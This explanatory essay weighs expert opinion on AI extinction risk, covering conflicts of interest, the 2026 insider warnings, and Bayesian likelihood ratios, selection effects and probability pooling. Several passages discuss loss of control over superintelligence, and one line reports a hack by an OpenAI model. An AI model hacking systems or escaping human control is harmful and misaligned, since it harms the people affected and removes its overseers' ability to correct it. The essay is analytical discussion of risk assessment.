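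The AI experts were less wrong about AI progress, but so far nobody can use this track record to favour either camp on extinction risk. The institute compared individual participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations all close to zero, so the better forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others. Thirty-eight questions make a modest test, and the next batch comes due in 2030.

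### Interests

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This difference could arise without anyone lying, because an interest can distort a sincere person's judgement too. Goldman says a layperson with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no such interest over one who does.

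In October 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anybody can download and modify. He worries that frightened legislators will impose rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Hinton answered on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which doesn't fit the idea of a big-tech conspiracy. This is a good defense of Hinton himself, but not of the company heads who signed the 2023 Statement, against whom Ng's charge is more plausible.

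LeCun has also blamed effective altruism, which pays for much of the work on AI risk. Marcus, who shares some of this suspicion, estimates the total funding at perhaps a billion dollars. The suspicion applies more to Bengio than to Hinton, because in 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI with money from donors who share his fears.

The sceptics also have commercial interests. While LeCun worked at Meta, the company gave away its models and stood to lose from rules against doing so. Investors in his new company, AMI Labs, are backing his view that language models are a dead end, the same view that leads him to think today's systems are harmless. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, sells courses on AI and joined Amazon's board in 2024. Public fear of AI would hurt all of these businesses.

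Hinton seems to have the least to gain of the four, which is a reason to think that nobody has bought his opinion. But that doesn't make his opinion accurate, since he had no obvious stake in the future of radiology either and his forecast about it was wrong.

### The insider warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

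Staff had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important people still at Anthropic agreed in public, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, the figure the BBC then asked Hinton about. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if we build superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported both statements.

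The argument for listening to such people is that they work with new systems before anyone else does and may see failures that their employers don't publish. Marcus partly agrees. He thinks Coxon was well placed to testify about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, and that Hubinger's post supports Coxon's account. But he sees less reason to credit either company's staff with broad knowledge of the world outside their technical field, which they would need to judge whether a powerful AI system could cause human extinction.

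In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) goes further, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable on this subject. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to the hack by OpenAI's model that summer, which had already been in the news. Ball says he could have made up the same story without inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hinton's fellow alarmist Hubinger had arrived at his number.

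Both complaints are fair, but they show only that the insiders offered no special evidence for extinction, not that insiders are worse judges than other people. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but still underestimated it. Not all of those experts worked in industry, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that being close to AI mainly makes people exaggerate.

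A stronger reason for caution is that people who already fear AI are more likely to join a safety team. Hubinger's estimate may therefore reflect why he took the job more than anything he has seen in it. A change of mind would be better evidence. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote a few hours before Coxon's announcement that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Clark said he wasn't sure, and he was talking about speed, not extinction, but something had evidently changed his view.

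Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. A company may well profit if people think its product is immensely powerful, but it is harder to see how it profits when a senior researcher tells prospective investors that the company doesn't know how to control what it is trying to build. Coxon gave up his job, and even Ball thinks both men were sincere.

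Hubinger is an excellent source on whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling superintelligence, because he leads a team that would be working on one and had good reasons not to admit that the company lacks one. But he has no better record than Hinton or LeCun on whether everyone will be dead within ten years.

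## How far expert opinion should move an estimate

Learning that Hinton is alarmed should raise a listener's estimate of the risk only if he would have been less likely to be alarmed had the risk been small. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 should leave the estimate unchanged.

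To apply a ratio, the listener converts a starting probability into odds (the chance that the hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false) and multiplies them by the ratio. The new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that extinction risk is serious, meaning about 10%, and an 80% chance that it is practically nil. The odds that it is serious are then 0.25. Suppose also that Hinton had a 60% chance of becoming alarmed if the risk is serious and a 20% chance if it isn't, since a persuasive but mistaken argument could also have alarmed him. His alarm is three times as likely if the risk is serious, so it triples the odds to 0.75, which raises the probability that the risk is serious to 43%.

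How much Bengio's alarm adds depends on how he reached it. If he worked from separate evidence, his alarm might also have a ratio of 3. But if he saw the same chatbots and read the same arguments as Hinton, anyone could have guessed his alarm from Hinton's, whether or not the risk was serious, and his ratio might be only 1.2. Suppose also that LeCun's dismissal is half as likely if the risk is serious as if it isn't, a ratio of 0.5.

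| Chance that the risk is serious | Bengio has separate evidence | Bengio shares Hinton's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
| After Hinton's alarm | 43% | 43% |
| After Bengio's alarm | 69% | 47% |
| After LeCun's dismissal | 53% | 31% |

In this example, the estimate depends more on whether Bengio's evidence is separate from Hinton's (a difference of 22 percentage points) than on whether LeCun gives an opinion (16 points). Hinton and Bengio share much of their evidence. Both concluded around the time of ChatGPT that human-level AI might be close, and both rely on the argument that gaining control helps achieve almost any goal. Bengio's ratio is therefore probably nearer to 1.2 than to 3. His account of the mechanism is more detailed than Hinton's, which makes it worth reading but doesn't make him a second independent source. LeCun knew the same chatbots and argument but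 came to the opposite conclusion, so the shared evidence can't be overwhelming.

Because "serious" here means a 10% chance of extinction, a 53% chance that the risk is serious implies only about a 5% chance of extinction. The listener's extinction estimate therefore rose from 2% to about 5% or 3%.

### Picking out famous names

The example assumes that nobody chose the three men for their opinions, but campaigners and journalists often choose whom to quote on that basis. To see why this matters, suppose 20 equally eminent researchers make up their minds independently, and each has a 30% chance of being alarmed if the risk is serious and a 10% chance if it isn't (these numbers are also invented).

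A campaigner who can choose from 20 experts will nearly always find one who is alarmed. The chance that at least one is alarmed is 99.9% if the risk is serious and 88% if it isn't. The ratio between these is only 1.1, so hearing from that expert would raise the listener's probability that the risk is serious from 20% to just 22%.

A full count is far more informative. If exactly six of the 20 are alarmed, each of the six multiplies the odds by 3 and each of the other 14 multiplies them by 0.78 (70% divided by 90%). The combined ratio is about 22, and the listener's estimate rises from 20% to 84%. If exactly two are alarmed, the ratio is about 0.1, which is strong evidence that the risk is not serious, even though a campaigner could still truthfully announce that two eminent researchers were alarmed.

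The ratio of 22 depends heavily on the researchers having formed their views independently. Suppose that the first alarmed researcher persuaded the other five, so that the alarm of each of those five has a ratio of only 1.2, while the 14 calm ones made up their own minds. The combined ratio falls to about 0.2, and the same six out of 20 become evidence against the risk. But it would be unfair to assume influence on only one side. The calm researchers may also be following their colleagues, or may never have looked into the matter, and in either case their opinions should count for less than 14 independent judgments.

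*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes 11 prominent researchers, all of whom signed the 2023 Statement. It is an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The researchers' numbers measure different things. Paul Christiano gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly damaged its future by then. In 2011, Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" about the year after human-level AI arrives, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The best evidence in the supplement is the 2022 AI Impacts survey, cited in its opening sentence, because AI Impacts didn't choose its respondents for their opinions.

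Two of the three Turing laureates are alarmed. Nobody picked these three to make a case about AI risk, so their views are better evidence for the alarmed side than two names picked from a long list. But they are only three people, and they share most of their evidence.

### Changes of mind

Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds, which seems more informative than a lifelong worry. Someone who has always feared machines would be alarmed whatever the evidence, so their alarm has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Someone who became afraid after decades of building the technology has presumably reacted to something.

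Hinton changed his mind mostly because of the speed of progress. In the early 2023 interview transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 or less. Asked whether five years was silly, he said he wouldn't completely rule it out, whereas a few years earlier he would have said "no way". Bengio's change of mind was also about timing. These changes of mind are good evidence that AI was advancing faster than its inventors had expected, and progress since then has supported that conclusion. They are much weaker evidence that a superintelligent system would kill people, because neither man says he learned anything comparable about that.

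The selection problem also affects evidence from experts who changed their minds. A pioneer who turns against his own invention is more likely to make headlines than a researcher who looks into the danger and stops worrying. Ng is a partial exception, since he grew more dismissive after seeking out people who saw the danger. Anyone who counts Hinton's change of mind as evidence should count Ng's as well.

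### Hinton's two probabilities

Hinton has given two different estimates of the existential risk from AI. Both come from a question-and-answer session with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which appeared on video in June 2024. Hinton said he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He said a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" is about 10 to 20%.

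Hinton's independent estimate is above 50%, and his 10 to 20% is what remains after he defers to his colleagues. If they said 5%, he would have to give their view nearly four-fifths of the weight to move from 50% to 15%. That much deference is admirably modest, but the people Hinton knows aren't a random sample of the field, and many researchers have never heard of the argument that worries him. He could reasonably have deferred less to those who haven't considered it.

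*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only the higher figure. It describes this as Hinton's personal estimate but omits that he thinks a lower number is more plausible once he considers what others believe. News reports usually omit the higher figure and give the 10 to 20% as though it were his own assessment.

Averaging Hinton's adjusted estimate of 15% with a sceptic's estimate counts the sceptics twice, because he had already lowered his number from an independent 50% to take account of their views. If the sceptic says 0.01%, the average is about 7.5% with Hinton's adjusted estimate and about 25% with his independent one. A listener who relies on Hinton alone should use the adjusted estimate, but one who is pooling several people's opinions should use everyone's independent estimates. Experts seldom say which kind they are giving.

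Hinton's more recent figures don't fit either estimate neatly. Six weeks after he told the BBC that 1% would be a silly estimate, Alpañés (2026) quoted him in the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*: "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". He may have had a different period or outcome in mind, but anyone who simply adopted his latest number would have cut their estimate tenfold in those six weeks. Hinton admits that such estimates are guesses.

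### Pooling probabilities

Someone who does have independent estimates must still choose how to combine them. The simple average of 50% and 0.01% is about 25%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which for two people is the square root of the product of their odds. Here the odds are 1 and about 0.0001, so their geometric mean is about 0.01, a probability of about 1%, which is roughly 25 times smaller than the simple average.

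Simple averaging is right for a listener who thinks one of the two experts is correct but has no idea which. The geometric mean of their odds makes more sense if both are working from the same evidence and could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. It also handles new evidence consistently. If both experts learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3, their odds triple, and so does the geometric mean. Simple averaging gives 37.5% if the experts update before their probabilities are averaged, but 50% if the same ratio is applied to their old average of 25%.

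However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny numbers. Replacing the sceptic's 0.01% with Ng's one in 10 million lowers the pooled figure from 1% to 0.03%, although few people could explain what would make them hold one of those views rather than the other. The simple average hardly changes. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* that Huang said there is a "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030. Taken literally, that estimate makes the geometric mean for 2030 zero, whatever everyone else believes.

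Both methods also undercount independent evidence. Suppose two people start at 20%, and each finds a different piece of evidence with a ratio of 3. Each reaches 43%, so either kind of average is 43%. But someone with both pieces would be at 69%, as in the table above. This is one reason to ask experts for their reasoning as well as their numbers.

Neither method can help if the numbers describe different events. In *Enough predictions*, Scribner (2026) describes Hinton's 10 to 20% as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, while Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. A person could easily believe that AI will cause collapse without believing that it will wipe out humanity.

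### Arguments from the disagreement itself

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a conclusion from the fact that experts disagree, regardless of how many are on each side. In another of their book's supplements, *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, they say that nearly every scientist in the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe, whereas the three deep-learning laureates are split. They see this as a sign of an immature field. Immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter were nowhere near building a bomb. But AI companies "grow" their systems by training and can make them more powerful without understanding them. If physicists could grow bombs that way, their disagreement about what the bombs would do would not be reassuring.

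Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they investigated the possibility by calculation before the first test. That is a closer parallel to AI extinction risk than thermonuclear war, which is a poor comparison because nobody doubted that hydrogen bombs kill people. AI researchers have no such calculation for extinction, which supports the claim that their field is immature.

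Researchers in an immature field, who don't understand their own systems, would probably disagree about extinction whether or not the danger was real, so their disagreement has a likelihood ratio of around 1 and doesn't favour the alarmed side. It does count against confidence, including the confidence in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If AI is still at the stage of alchemy, as they say, Hinton and Bengio are alchemists too, and their warnings are weaker evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the disagreement does not establish their thesis, and tell readers to judge the arguments instead.

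AI Impacts included expert opinion in its list of ten arguments for existential risk. One critic objected that AI experts have a terrible record on this subject. In the critic's view, they mostly dismissed the idea of human-level AI, and only about five years earlier one could have argued convincingly that nearly all of them rejected the risk. Their present concern therefore can't be worth much more than their earlier dismissal, unless someone can explain why their judgment has improved so much.

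This objection has some merit, but the old consensus was partly an illusion. In 2016, when AI Impacts first asked researchers about extremely bad outcomes, the median answer was already 5%, according to Grace, the same as in 2023. The compelling case would have relied on the people who spoke up and on polls like Etzioni's that had no question about danger. The critic is right that experts' forecasts are unreliable, but that unreliability moves every expert's likelihood ratio towards 1, so a listener who discounts Hinton for this reason must also discount LeCun. An obvious explanation for why some experts changed their minds is that AI improved much faster than they had expected.

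Grace claims less for expert opinion than many people who cite her surveys do. She says the forecasts are rough and vary so widely that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group might still do well. But even unreliable guesses are enough to show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. This matters because, as Grace points out, people have often said that nobody in the field is worried, which would give the public a strong reason to relax if it were true.

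A hand-picked list of worried experts is useful only for refuting the claim that no experts are worried. One worried expert is enough to do that, however that expert was found. The list can't show how common the worry is or whether it is justified.

Grace concludes that the results support serious investigation, and that urgent, dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Justifying an investigation takes much weaker evidence than showing that a risk is high. For example, doctors have good reason to order another test after an abnormal screening mammogram, even though most women they call back turn out not to have cancer.

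Hinton defends his figure by saying that nobody would get into a vehicle with a 10% chance of crashing, which treats these two standards as one. His defence assumes the 10%, which he says nobody knows how to estimate. The comparison works better as an argument for inspecting the vehicle. Even a 1% chance of a fatal crash would be reason enough to do that, so an inspection would be justified under most of the disputed estimates. It would not be justified if Ng were right, because a one in 10 million chance would make the vehicle safer than almost any other on the road. To justify an investigation, expert testimony only has to make it unreasonable to be as sure as Ng is.
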